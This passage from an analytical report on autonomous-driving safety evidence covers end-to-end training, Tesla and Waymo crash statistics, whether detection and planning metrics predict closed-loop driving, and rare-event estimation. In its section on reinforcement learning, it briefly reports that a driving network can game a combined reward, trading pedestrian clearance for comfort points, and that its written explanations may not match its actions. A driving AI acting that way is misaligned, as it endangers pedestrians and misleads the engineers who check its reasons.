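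Supporters of end-to-end training also argue that separately trained components are optimised for the wrong targets. A detector's training may penalise it equally for missing a car parked in a side street and a car braking just ahead. End-to-end training uses errors in the final path to adjust every layer, back to the one that receives raw sensor data. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, write that the network can then learn internal representations suited to driving as a whole.

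The third argument is that end-to-end training can handle rare situations, which are too varied for engineers to cover with rules. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, networks trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to construction zones, emergency vehicles and unusual pedestrian behaviour without being programmed to do so. They regard version 12 of Tesla's FSD, released in 2024, as the turning point, because one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. But examples of good behaviour in unusual situations do not show how often the network fails in them.

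### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

Training usually begins with imitation. Developers collect N recorded moments of human driving, each with an observation oᵢ (such as camera images) and the path yᵢ that the human took. They then adjust the network π to minimise

(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

where L measures the difference between the two paths. This produces natural driving in common situations. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, explain why it isn't enough. Small errors build up once the network controls the car, and good drivers rarely get into the situations from which it would need to learn to recover. The formula can also give the same score to a smooth path and one with needless hard braking, if both lie equally far from the human's.

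Developers therefore continue training with reinforcement learning, mostly in simulation. The network tries different paths, and each receives a reward R based on collisions, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. Training raises the average reward, while a penalty keeps the network close to what it learned by imitation. In one common method, the network proposes several paths for the same scene, and each path's reward is compared with their average. If four paths past the van score 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, so training makes the last two more likely and the first less likely.

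If all four paths score about the same, as they often do in routine scenes, the network learns almost nothing. It also cannot improve a manoeuvre it never tries. Yang and colleagues add that the network may raise a combined score by exploiting an easy part of it, without driving better overall. For example, a more comfortable ride might raise the score enough to offset the penalty for passing slightly closer to pedestrians.

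Many end-to-end networks can also produce outputs for people to inspect, such as a map of occupied space, a forecast of movement or a written reason for braking. These outputs help engineers find faults, but the driving need not depend on them. A network could display a pedestrian correctly and still fail to account for her when choosing a path. Written explanations also do not always reflect the car's decision. According to Yang and colleagues, the training of one driving model, Alpamayo-R1, penalises explanations that do not match what the car does.

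### Assurance without component requirements

The AMLAS requirements for a stop sign detector make sense because the car's decision component acts on its detections. A purely end-to-end system has no such detector. If the system also outputs a list of signs, engineers could test that list, but a good result would not show that the car stops at them. Engineers therefore have to state requirements for the car's behaviour and test the whole system against them. Retraining can change any of that behaviour, so they cannot reuse evidence from earlier tests, even for behaviour they did not intend to change.

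A checker can reduce how much safety depends on the end-to-end network. NVIDIA runs its network alongside a conventional rule-based system. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an evaluator that monitors the network's confidence and switches to the conventional system when that confidence falls. This works only if confidence falls when the network is wrong, which may not happen if, for example, it mistakes a painted wall for open road.

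### Does end-to-end training need exponentially more data?

The best-known theoretical objection comes from Mobileye, which sells a competing design. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) first note that showing a system fails with probability at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples, as with the rule of three. They expect training the system to take several orders of magnitude more examples.

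They then consider a modular system in which an accident requires several things to go wrong together. For example, a camera system misses a vehicle, a radar system misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Call these events z₁, z₂ and z₃. If each is nearly independent of those before it, with c as in Mobileye's later argument about redundant sensors, then

P(all three) ≤ c³ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × P(z₃)

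In their example, each probability is one in a million and c is 1.1, so the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, about 16 million examples without any of the three events would establish the individual limits with 95% confidence. Testing the combination directly would take more than 2 × 10¹⁸ examples without a failure. Each further independent event multiplies the number of examples needed for the direct test by about a million but hardly changes the number needed for the separate tests, so the difference grows exponentially with the number of events.

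The argument depends on near-independence. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend this assumption by saying that vehicles in dangerous positions are close and therefore easy to detect, and that rare types of vehicle are more likely to be at the roadside than directly ahead. This is plausible for a car in front on a motorway, but a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van is dangerous for the same reason that she is hard to see. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall but one in 20 of those who are partly hidden. If half of the pedestrians in dangerous positions are partly hidden, it misses about 2.5% of pedestrians in those positions, so c is about 25. If c is 25 for all three events, the bound is roughly 12,000 times weaker than if c is 1.1.

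A second assumption is that the probability of the car failing although every part works is close to zero. Their bound for the complete system adds this probability to twice the sum of the parts' failure probabilities. They give a tyre explosion as an example of such a failure, but the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco suggest that unforeseen interactions between parts can also cause one. Showing by testing that such failures occur in fewer than one trial in 10⁹ would take about 3 billion trials of the whole car, as many as an end-to-end system would need.

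The reduction in testing also comes from redundancy and from knowing how rare dangerous situations are, and an end-to-end developer can use both. Testers can measure how often the whole network fails in dangerous situations and multiply that rate by how often those situations occur, as importance sampling does. A developer could also build two end-to-end channels with different sensors. The paper's claim that end-to-end systems cannot avoid the 1/ε requirement therefore holds only if testers treat the system as a single black box and make no assumptions about traffic.

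More recent results in learning theory are mixed. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) considers learners that see only the starting point and final answer of a process with T steps. In the worst case, the number of examples they need grows linearly with T rather than exponentially. However, finding a good solution can take an impractical amount of computing even when the individual steps are easy to learn. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a case where the individual steps take many examples to learn, but an end-to-end learner needs none because every possible rule gives the same answer after two steps. Similarly, a driving network may not need to distinguish a van from a lorry if it would drive past both in the same way. Neither result is about driving, so they do not settle which approach needs less data there.

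### Waymo's objection

In August 2026, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He said Waymo had tried the same tools and found too few safeguards. Neither the interview nor the accompanying blog post explains how Waymo measured this or how far the systems fell short. As Axios points out, Waymo would benefit if regulators adopted standards that favour its long testing record.

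Waymo agrees with much of the criticism of older modular systems. It replaced its many specialised models, which it calls "modular spaghetti", with a few large ones that learn from data what is relevant. Waymo found that the model trained on images and text was poor at judging space and too slow for real-time control, so that model only gives hints about complicated scenes, such as an officer directing traffic by hand. A faster part of the system controls the car.

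The disagreement is therefore mainly about what a developer should add to a large learned driver. Developers of end-to-end systems can answer that they offer inspectable outputs, as Waymo does, and that NVIDIA's conventional fallback serves much the same purpose as Waymo's validation layer. Tesla's reliance on cameras is a separate issue from end-to-end training, since the car maker Rivian also trains its driving model end to end but plans to use cameras, radar and a forward-facing laser sensor. If Tesla's cars perform badly in fog, that may be a reason to add sensors rather than to divide the network into stages.

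### Miles under human supervision

Tesla's main statistical evidence comes from supervised driving with FSD. According to Tesla figures reported by Nebot and Berrio Perez, cars with FSD engaged travel about 5.1 million miles per major collision on non-highway roads, compared with 0.7 million for the US average. That is about seven times as far, but only 1.7 times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

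The smaller figure is more informative because both groups drive similar cars. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid. Tesla had no comparable national split between highway and other driving, so it applied the split from its own manually driven cars to the national average. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions in a similar way. Even the comparison within the fleet does not fully account for where and when people choose to use FSD. For example, drivers may take over before a difficult junction, and the miles that follow count as manual.

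These figures measure a human and software driving together. Suppose that the software would crash at rate h if nobody intervened, and that drivers prevent a share s of those crashes. The observed rate is then

h × (1 − s)

The value of s cannot be determined from Tesla's figures. The table shows how much s affects the result, assuming that supervising drivers cause no crashes of their own.

| Share of crashes that drivers prevent | Miles per major collision without them |
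|---|---|
| none | 5.1 million |
| 50% | 2.6 million |
| 86% | 0.7 million, the US average |
| 99% | 51,000 |

If drivers prevent more than about 86% of the crashes the software would otherwise have, the software alone is worse than the US average. The threshold is only 41% when the comparison is with manually driven Teslas. A good supervised record therefore doesn't show that removing the driver is safe, however many miles it covers, though a poor one would be a good reason to keep the driver. Developers could estimate the share of crashes that drivers prevent by replaying each takeover in simulation without the driver's action, but the estimate would depend on the simulator.

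Supervised driving also leaves out some of a driverless car's tasks. When FSD gets stuck or has a collision, a person decides what to do next, so those miles would not expose a fault like the one that made the Cruise robotaxi drive on. Waymo describes improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone as a "false summit", partly because human supervisors may smooth over unusual situations without noticing. The same problem affects robotaxi tests with a safety monitor on board. Electrek calculated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 62,500 miles in their first 250,000 miles with monitors, but had no data on how often the monitors prevented a crash.

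Raw crash counts do not resolve the matter either. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in partly redacted federal records. These reports show that a supervising driver does not prevent every serious crash. They do not give a crash rate, and an engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash.

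### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with monitors in the cars and started removing them in January 2026. Its driverless mileage is still small but growing quickly. In July 2026 it claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 3 September it claimed 1 million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes that this figure may include supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

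*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes in reports to NHTSA from May to September, over nearly 2 million miles since January. Motorhead says that crashes have risen faster than mileage, but Tesla's mileage claims suggest the opposite for the driverless cars. If those cars had covered about half a million miles by the end of July, their crash rate fell from 18 per million miles up to then (nine crashes) to 10 per million in August and September (15 crashes over about 1.5 million miles). With so few crashes, the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

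The counts do not show that the cars are less safe than human drivers, because the federal reports include minor contacts. Teoh and colleagues found that 22% of robotaxi crashes merited a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla's 24 crashes, about five would have merited one, or 2.6 per million miles, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 6. That interval includes their rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates. According to EVwire, in two of Tesla's crashes in mid-2026, the robotaxi was stationary and another driver caused the collision.

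Crashes involving the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, need to be interpreted with similar care. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists eight crashes in the car's first two months of service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened during driverless service at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes that caused injuries happened at higher speeds, during tests with a test driver.

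In Motorhead's count, remote human drivers were controlling Tesla robotaxis in five crashes, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own. The software did not cause these crashes, but its driverless record partly depends on people taking over when it fails. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote person driving at the time of the crash.

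Tesla issued its first robotaxi safety report in October, according to a machine-written news item, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). Tesla reported no injuries and no airbag deployments over 4.99 million kilometres (about 3.1 million miles), compared with an expected nine injury crashes and four airbag-deployment crashes for human drivers. If those estimates are right, a system that crashed as often as human drivers would have no injury crashes over that distance about once in 8,000 times, and no airbag deployments about once in 55.

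The injury count is uncertain. A federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a robotaxi that hit a pothole in Dallas in September at about 29 mph. A rider later claimed to have sought medical care. Counting this case, one injury crash against nine expected would still be a good result. The total mileage also includes California, where Motorhead says Tesla cannot yet offer paid driverless rides, so some of the miles may have been supervised. Cars that run only from 6 am to midnight also avoid the early morning hours, which a human benchmark may include. The mileage is far too small to support any conclusion about deaths.

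Outsiders can now examine more of the evidence. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla was withholding its crash descriptions as confidential business information, but the newer reports include them. Speeding is also a concern. In October, NHTSA (2026) began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 cars, exceed speed limits in active school zones. The agency listed no crashes and had not decided whether to investigate further. An engineer could look for the school-zone rule in a modular system's planner, but somebody has to test a car with an end-to-end network in school zones at different hours.

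### A safety case for SimLingo

Some end-to-end models also take instructions in words. SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, uses camera images and text to produce driving actions and written explanations. A passenger's instruction can create a new hazard, for example if the car obeys an order to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable safety arguments for this kind of system.

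They adapt the car industry's hazard analysis. For each of nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing, they ask what would happen if SimLingo followed a dangerous instruction. They also add "safe events", which describe what should happen when it follows a safe one. From this analysis they build two argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting suitable ones. Each pattern divides its claim by driving situation into parts that a developer can support with evidence. Engineers can therefore structure this part of a safety case without dividing the network into components.

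The resulting claims are still vague. One goal is that SimLingo can process camera information "properly", whereas the SMIRK safety case sets numerical limits on missed pedestrians. The SimLingo case applies only in the CARLA simulator, and part of the reason for accepting safe instructions is to avoid the simulator's penalty points. Yu and colleagues call their method an initial approach and plan to extend it to ambiguous and hostile instructions.

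Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the scene, and SimLingo uses the same network to interpret the scene and respond to the instruction. If the network misses a person behind the car, it may classify an order to reverse as safe and carry it out. A developer would therefore need evidence that the network detects the hazards that make an instruction dangerous.

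## Do component scores predict safe driving?

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues needed about four minutes to score a detector on recorded data and three days to drive with it around a simulated test course. If these scores predicted how well the car drives, developers could base much more of a safety argument on component evidence. Researchers have tested this for detectors and planners. Some found correlations above 0.9 between scores and simulated collisions, while others found almost no relation between a planner's score and how well it drove.

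### What detection scores measure

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and developers choose the threshold above which a box counts as a detection. Precision is the share of detections that are real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so a perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for all object classes.

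The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), from the public dataset of the same name, gives half its weight to mAP and half to the quality of the correct detections:

NDS = ½ mAP + ⅒ Σ (1 − min(1, eₖ))

The five errors eₖ concern position, size, heading, speed and attributes, such as whether a vehicle is parked.

Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians, ten in the car's path and 90 on pavements it has already passed. Detector A misses five of the people on the pavements, detector B misses five of those in the path, and neither reports anyone who isn't there. Both detectors have an average precision of 0.95, and both have an NDS of 0.875 if each of its five error terms is 0.2, even though B misses half the people the car could hit.

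### Judging a detector by its effect on the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed to score a detector by how much its errors change the car's plan. They run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results:

PKL = Σ D( p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects) )

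Here x is the car's position at a future moment, and p is the probability that the planner gives to each position. The sum covers the moments of the next four seconds. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution Q departs from another, P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

Suppose that, given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% probability to continuing and 10% to stopping. If missing a car in a side street doesn't change these probabilities, D is zero. If a phantom obstacle ahead changes them to 50% each, D is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

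To test the idea, Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles at a time from annotated scenes. NDS stayed roughly the same whichever vehicles they deleted, but PKL rose when the missing vehicles were close or fast. They then picked 75 scenes in which the two measures disagreed about which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, and asked online workers to judge. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses and with NDS in the rest. Some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task, for example by thinking that the car had already hit something. The survey also measured how dangerous the errors looked to people, which may differ from how dangerous they were.

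Li and Yang (2023) object in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* that the size of a change in the plan is a poor guide to the harm a perception error causes. A falsely detected traffic cone may cause a long but harmless detour, while a small swerve may end in a collision. An error can also matter without changing the path. In one of their examples, the car passes between two falsely detected cones exactly as it would have driven on an empty road, but the planner rates that path as much riskier.

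Li and Yang therefore compare how strongly the planner prefers its chosen action. In another of their examples, a car must drive on past a cone or brake hard. The planner assigns a cost of 10 points to hitting the cone and 5 to braking. The cone is actually at the roadside, so driving on is better by 5 points. If perception wrongly places the cone in the car's path, driving on has a cost of 10 and the car brakes unnecessarily. In a milder error, perception gives a 40% probability that the cone is in the path. Driving on then has an expected cost of 4, so the car still drives on, but the margin over braking shrinks from 5 points to 1. PKL could miss this error if the planner's output stayed the same. Li and Yang's method detects it, but requires a planner that assigns explicit costs to actions, which many end-to-end networks do not do.

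### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

Schreier and colleagues noted that nobody proposing a new detection metric had shown that it correlated with driving performance better than average precision did. They trained eight designs of lidar detector and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, giving 16 detectors. They put each detector in the same simulated car, with the same tracker and learned planner, and drove it along 36 routes of about 1.5 km in heavy traffic. The planner received lane positions and traffic lights directly from the CARLA simulator, so the detectors only had to find other road users.

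The researchers recorded collisions and CARLA's driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic offences. The table gives the absolute values of Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

| Score on logged data | With collisions | With driving score |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.852 |
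| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average precision adjusted for heading | 0.894 | 0.742 |
| Average displacement of the planned path | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Displacement of the path's end point | 0.653 | 0.703 |

The standard scores predicted collisions well, although they do not account for where an object is. The two scores based on the plan did worse, which is consistent with Li and Yang's objection. But these two scores measure the distance in metres between two planned paths, so the experiment did not test PKL itself.

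Detectors A and B show that detectors with equal scores can differ in how dangerous they are, but A and B are invented examples that differ only in where they fail. A real detector that is better at finding distant vehicles is usually better at finding near ones too, so even a crude score can rank detectors roughly. Giving more weight to near objects still raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.955.

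The figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 detectors. If the detectors are treated as independent, the 95% interval is about 0.75 to 0.97 for NDS and 0.44 to 0.92 for the average displacement of the path. The true uncertainty is larger because the detectors come in pairs of the same design. Schreier and colleagues caution that a different planner might depend on different information about objects.

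### A score for covering the near side

Suppose the back of a lorry is 10 metres ahead. One detector places it at 11 metres and another at 9. Both are off by one metre, but only the first error could make the car brake too late. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, designed a score that treats these errors differently. It multiplies the share of the object that the predicted box covers, as seen from the car, by a distance ratio that falls below 1 when the box is farther away than the object. The ratio is 10/11, or 0.91, for the first detector and 1 for the second.

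One study tested a new score on 12 camera detectors in a simulated car park, with 100 runs for each detector. A pedestrian crossed in front of the car, which braked fully if it detected anything within braking range. The correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS, and 0.925 for the average of NDS and the new score.

This result is promising, but the test was narrow. Ten of the 12 detectors were made by further training a single network, five with standard training and five with training that rewarded covering the whole object, which is close to what the new score measures. The correlation may therefore largely reflect differences between a few groups. The simple braking rule also left few decisions to a planner.

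In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to SparseDrive, an end-to-end network that also outputs detected objects. They changed its training to put more weight on the parts of objects nearest the car. Averaged over ten training runs, NDS fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, but so did the share of planned paths that led to a collision, from 0.111% to 0.078%. A developer choosing between the two versions by NDS would have picked the one with more collisions. Both collision rates come from recorded nuScenes scenes, so they do not show how either version would drive after its first mistake.

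### Planners and the human path

The usual open-loop score for a planner is its displacement error, the average distance between its planned path and the path the human driver took. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* that a planner can do well on this score without camera or lidar data. They built a simple network that received only the car's own recent motion. Its planning performance on nuScenes was similar to that of networks that used sensors, and its average displacement error was about 20% lower.

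*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) traces this result to an imbalance in the nuScenes dataset. About three quarters of its scenes involve simple straight driving, where continuing at the same speed nearly reproduces the human's path. A network that does this would score well on those scenes but would hit a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a van.

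The nuPlan benchmark scores planners both against recorded drives (open loop) and in simulation (closed loop). *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that the two scores were misaligned. A rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat every leading learned planner in closed loop. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) also found that learned planners did best in open loop and rule-based ones in closed loop. It warns of a possible bias, because the simulated traffic followed much the same rules as the winning planner.

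Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, tried to keep the speed of open-loop testing with a better score. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second path. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while other road users follow their recorded movements. The score is

collision × road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

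where "collision" and "road" are sub-scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area. Each normally drops to zero after a violation, which makes the whole score for that scene zero. The researchers compared 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners on 396 scenarios. The new score matched closed-loop results better than displacement did, for every type of planner they tried. Replacing the recorded traffic in the closed-loop tests with traffic that reacted to the car made little difference to the correlations, which eases the worry about biased traffic somewhat.

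They also removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. On the remaining scenes, a network that received only the car's own motion and its route instruction scored 65.6 out of 100, compared with about 84 for networks with sensors. Its collision sub-score was 93, compared with about 98 for the others, so a collision sub-score above 90 does not show that a planner can detect anything.

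### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results from NAVSIM with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short routes in CARLA. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a system's two ranks, and n is the number of systems.

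One paper reports a correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving performance across seven systems. If displacement error were a useful score, the correlation would be near −1, because smaller errors would go with better driving. The paper's seven pairs of results give a correlation of about −0.14, but neither figure differs reliably from zero. The NAVSIM scores predicted driving performance better across eight systems.

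| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|
| Complete score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |

Progress predicted good driving better than collision avoidance did, partly because of how Bench2Drive scores driving. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and by 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, while one that stops safely after 40% of the route scores 40. A planner can therefore gain more from finishing the route than from avoiding a collision.

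The eight systems also hardly differed on the collision sub-score, which ranged from 97.8 to 99.5. SafeDrive scored highest but came only fifth in closed loop. Excluding it raises the correlation for avoiding collisions from 0.45 to 0.67. Wang and colleagues argue that SafeDrive lost points for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of Bench2Drive behind these eight results reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. The systems also differ in their networks, sensors and training data, any of which could be responsible.

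Repeating a Bench2Drive test with the same system can change its driving score by about five points, which is more than the difference between some systems ranked next to each other. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the correlation is 0.5 to 0.98 for the complete NAVSIM score and −0.4 to 0.9 for its collision sub-score. The complete score clearly has some predictive value, but eight systems are too few to establish which part of it matters most.

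### Waymo's scaling study

Planners from different teams differ in many ways, so comparing them mixes the effects of those differences. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* by studying a single design at Waymo. They trained 84 models, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The training loss was higher when a model gave less probability to the movements that road users actually made. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the researchers increased model size, data and computing together.

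They then adapted models from this series to plan for the car and ran them in 30-second simulations, with a new plan every tenth of a second. The number of failed scenarios fell along a similar curve:

failures = a × Cᵇ + K

C is the training compute, b is negative, and K is a floor that more compute does not remove. Models in this family with lower open-loop loss therefore also drove better in closed loop.

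A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures could therefore fall even if the number of collisions did not. The researchers also adjusted the models to drive about equally assertively. This made the comparison fairer, but it removed a difference that is likely to matter between planners from different companies.

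The same design can produce different results. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that open-loop error fell steadily as the training data grew, but closed-loop performance did not improve at the same rate. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that both open-loop and closed-loop performance improved with more data.

### Why the results differ

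Much of the conflict disappears once it is clear what each study varied and what it counted as success.

| Study | What varied | Systems | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreier and colleagues | Lidar detector | 16 | Collisions | 0.907 (NDS) |
| Liao and colleagues | Camera detector, mostly its training | 12 | Collisions | 0.925 (combined score) |
| Wang and colleagues | Whole planning system | 7 | Progress and penalties | −0.36 (displacement error) |
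| Wang and colleagues | Whole planning system | 8 | Progress and penalties | 0.90 (NAVSIM score) |

When researchers change only the detector, any difference in collisions comes from the detector or random variation, so a detection score has a good chance of predicting it. A score must measure something close to the outcome to predict it when everything changes at once. Displacement error measures how closely a path matches one human path, but a safe planner may reasonably choose another. The NAVSIM score is closer to the outcome because it rewards progress and penalizes collisions, much as the closed-loop driving score does.

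How well a component score predicts driving performance can depend on the outcome chosen, even when the systems and test runs stay the same. In the experiment by Schreier and colleagues, giving near objects more weight made the component score better at predicting collisions but worse at predicting the driving score, because it favoured detectors that made the car drive defensively and complete less of its route. Developers who want evidence about safety should therefore check whether component scores correlate with collisions, preferably weighted by severity, and assess progress along the route separately.

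A high correlation also depends on comparing systems of very different quality. A correlation of 0.907 means that the score accounts for about 82% of the variation in collisions and leaves 18% unexplained. Now suppose a developer is choosing among good detectors whose scores are only a quarter as spread out. The explained variation shrinks to a sixteenth of its former size, from 0.82 to 0.051, but the unexplained 0.18 stays the same if the other influences are unchanged. The correlation is then

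√(0.051 / (0.051 + 0.177)) ≈ 0.47

Just before removing the driver, developers have to choose the best of the good detectors. The score that separated good detectors from bad ones would be a weak guide to that choice.

### From a ranking to a crash rate

None of these correlations provides a crash rate for a real car, and the tests are too short to measure one as low as safety requires. The 36 routes in Schreier and colleagues' tests total about 54 km. By the rule of three, completing them all without a collision would show only that the car collides less than once every 18 km. In the car park, 100 runs without a collision would put the collision rate below 3% per run. Even the best systems in Wang and colleagues' comparison failed about 30% of the Bench2Drive routes.

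Fitting a line through these results and extending it to safer cars does not solve the problem. Suppose the line predicts collisions to within half a collision per 100 km, which is accurate enough to compare systems that have several collisions over that distance. That margin equals 5,000 collisions per million kilometres, whereas American drivers are involved in about two police-reported crashes per million kilometres. A car with a predicted rate of zero could therefore still crash thousands of times as often as human drivers do.

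The causes of crashes also change as a system improves. If a detector misses many vehicles directly ahead, those misses cause most of the car's collisions, and average precision measures them well. Once developers have fixed such errors, most of the remaining crashes may come from rare combinations of events, like the one that led the Cruise robotaxi to drag a pedestrian. Two cars with equally good detectors could then have very different crash rates.

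In their 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues did use a correlation to estimate real collisions. They considered a road junction where self-driving cars have already reduced the number of collisions to 5.48 a year, and asked how many more the cars would avoid by using roadside sensors as well as their own. They assumed a correlation of 0.8 between detection score and collisions, a typical spread of 5 points in the score and an improvement of 7.5 points:

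reduction = 0.8 × (2.34 / 5) × 7.5 ≈ 2.81 collisions a year

This would cut collisions by 51%. But the calculation uses 2.34, the square root of 5.48, as its measure of variation. That number describes how much one junction's yearly count varies by chance, whereas the calculation should use how much collisions vary between cars with better and worse detectors. Applying the same method to 100 identical junctions together shows the error. They would have 548 collisions a year with a chance variation of 23.4, so the predicted reduction would be 28 collisions, or only 5%. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate relies on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop simulation and long-term field studies.

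Developers still need a pass mark for perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found no common method for deciding when perception is good enough for safe driving. A correlation can help developers decide which detector to test further, but they have to derive the pass mark from an acceptable collision rate, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues did for a simple road.

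## Does the evidence hold for rare events, new places and new software?

Test sets, simulators and crash records all describe driving that has already happened, mostly in cities where the fleet already operates and with software that developers have since replaced. A developer who relies on this evidence assumes that future driving will resemble past driving. That assumption is weakest for events nobody has recorded, cities the fleet has just entered and newly released software.

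### Estimating what is still unseen

Some unusual situations, such as a van parked across a lane, occur every day. Many more occur once in millions of miles, and engineers call these the long tail. These events are hard to learn from because they are so rare, a problem known as the curse of rarity. They are also hard to count because most of them are missing from the data.

A method due to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimates how much is missing. Suppose a fleet drives m miles and engineers sort every unusual event into kinds. If N₁ kinds occurred exactly once, the fleet will meet entirely new kinds at a rate of about

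N₁ / m

To see why, take a kind of event that happens at an average rate of λ per mile. Over m miles, it happens exactly once with probability λm e^(−λm) and never with probability e^(−λm). The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is therefore Σ λm e^(−λm), and the expected rate of events of unseen kinds is Σ λ e^(−λm), where both sums are over all kinds. This rate equals the expected number of kinds seen exactly once divided by m.

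For example, a fleet might record 1,000 unusual events in 10 million miles, with 300 kinds occurring only once. About 30 events of new kinds would then be likely in the next million miles. If one in 100 of these led to a crash with a serious injury, new kinds of event alone would cause 0.3 such crashes per million miles, which is more than the 0.21 that Waymo calculates for human drivers from all causes. If only one in 1,000 did, the figure would be 0.03. A developer therefore needs to know both how often surprises occur and how well the car copes with them in general.

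The estimate depends on how engineers sort the events. A pickup towed at an odd angle may count as a new kind or as one more towed vehicle, and finer categories produce more kinds seen only once. The formula also assumes that the world stays the same, so it cannot account for a new type of scooter.

### Does fixing known faults make the car safe?

Developers usually respond to a failure by finding and fixing its cause. Koopman has argued that this may leave much of the risk in place if the risk comes from a very large number of rare causes. The table compares two imaginary systems that start with the same crash rate. Developers drive each for 100 million miles and then fix the cause of every crash that occurred.

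| | Few common causes | Many rare causes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of causes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Each produces a crash once per | 10 million miles | 1 billion miles |
| Crashes per million miles at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Causes found in 100 million miles | all 10 | about 95 |
| Crashes per million miles after the fixes | almost none | 0.90 |

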